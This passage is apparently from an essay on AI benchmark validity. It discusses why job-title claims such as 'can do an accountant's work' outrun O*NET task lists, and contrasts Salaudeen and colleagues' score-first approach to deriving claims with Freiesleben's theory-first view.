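Job titles are harder to classify. O*NET lists an accountant's tasks, so "This model can do an accountant's work" sounds like a claim about a defined domain. But people who hear it may expect the model to notice when a client is hiding something, or to handle a tax law newer than the list. Adding tasks to the list won't show whether those expectations are reasonable, because they concern work nobody has yet described.

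Unlike Freiesleben, Salaudeen and colleagues are willing to start from an existing benchmark score and look for the claims it supports, because there are already so many benchmarks and nobody can build a new one for every claim. The resulting claim is often narrower than the designers hoped for, but this approach uses data that a strict theory-first rule would ignore. They still consider an explicit network vital for claims about constructs, and describe it as missing from AI evaluation.
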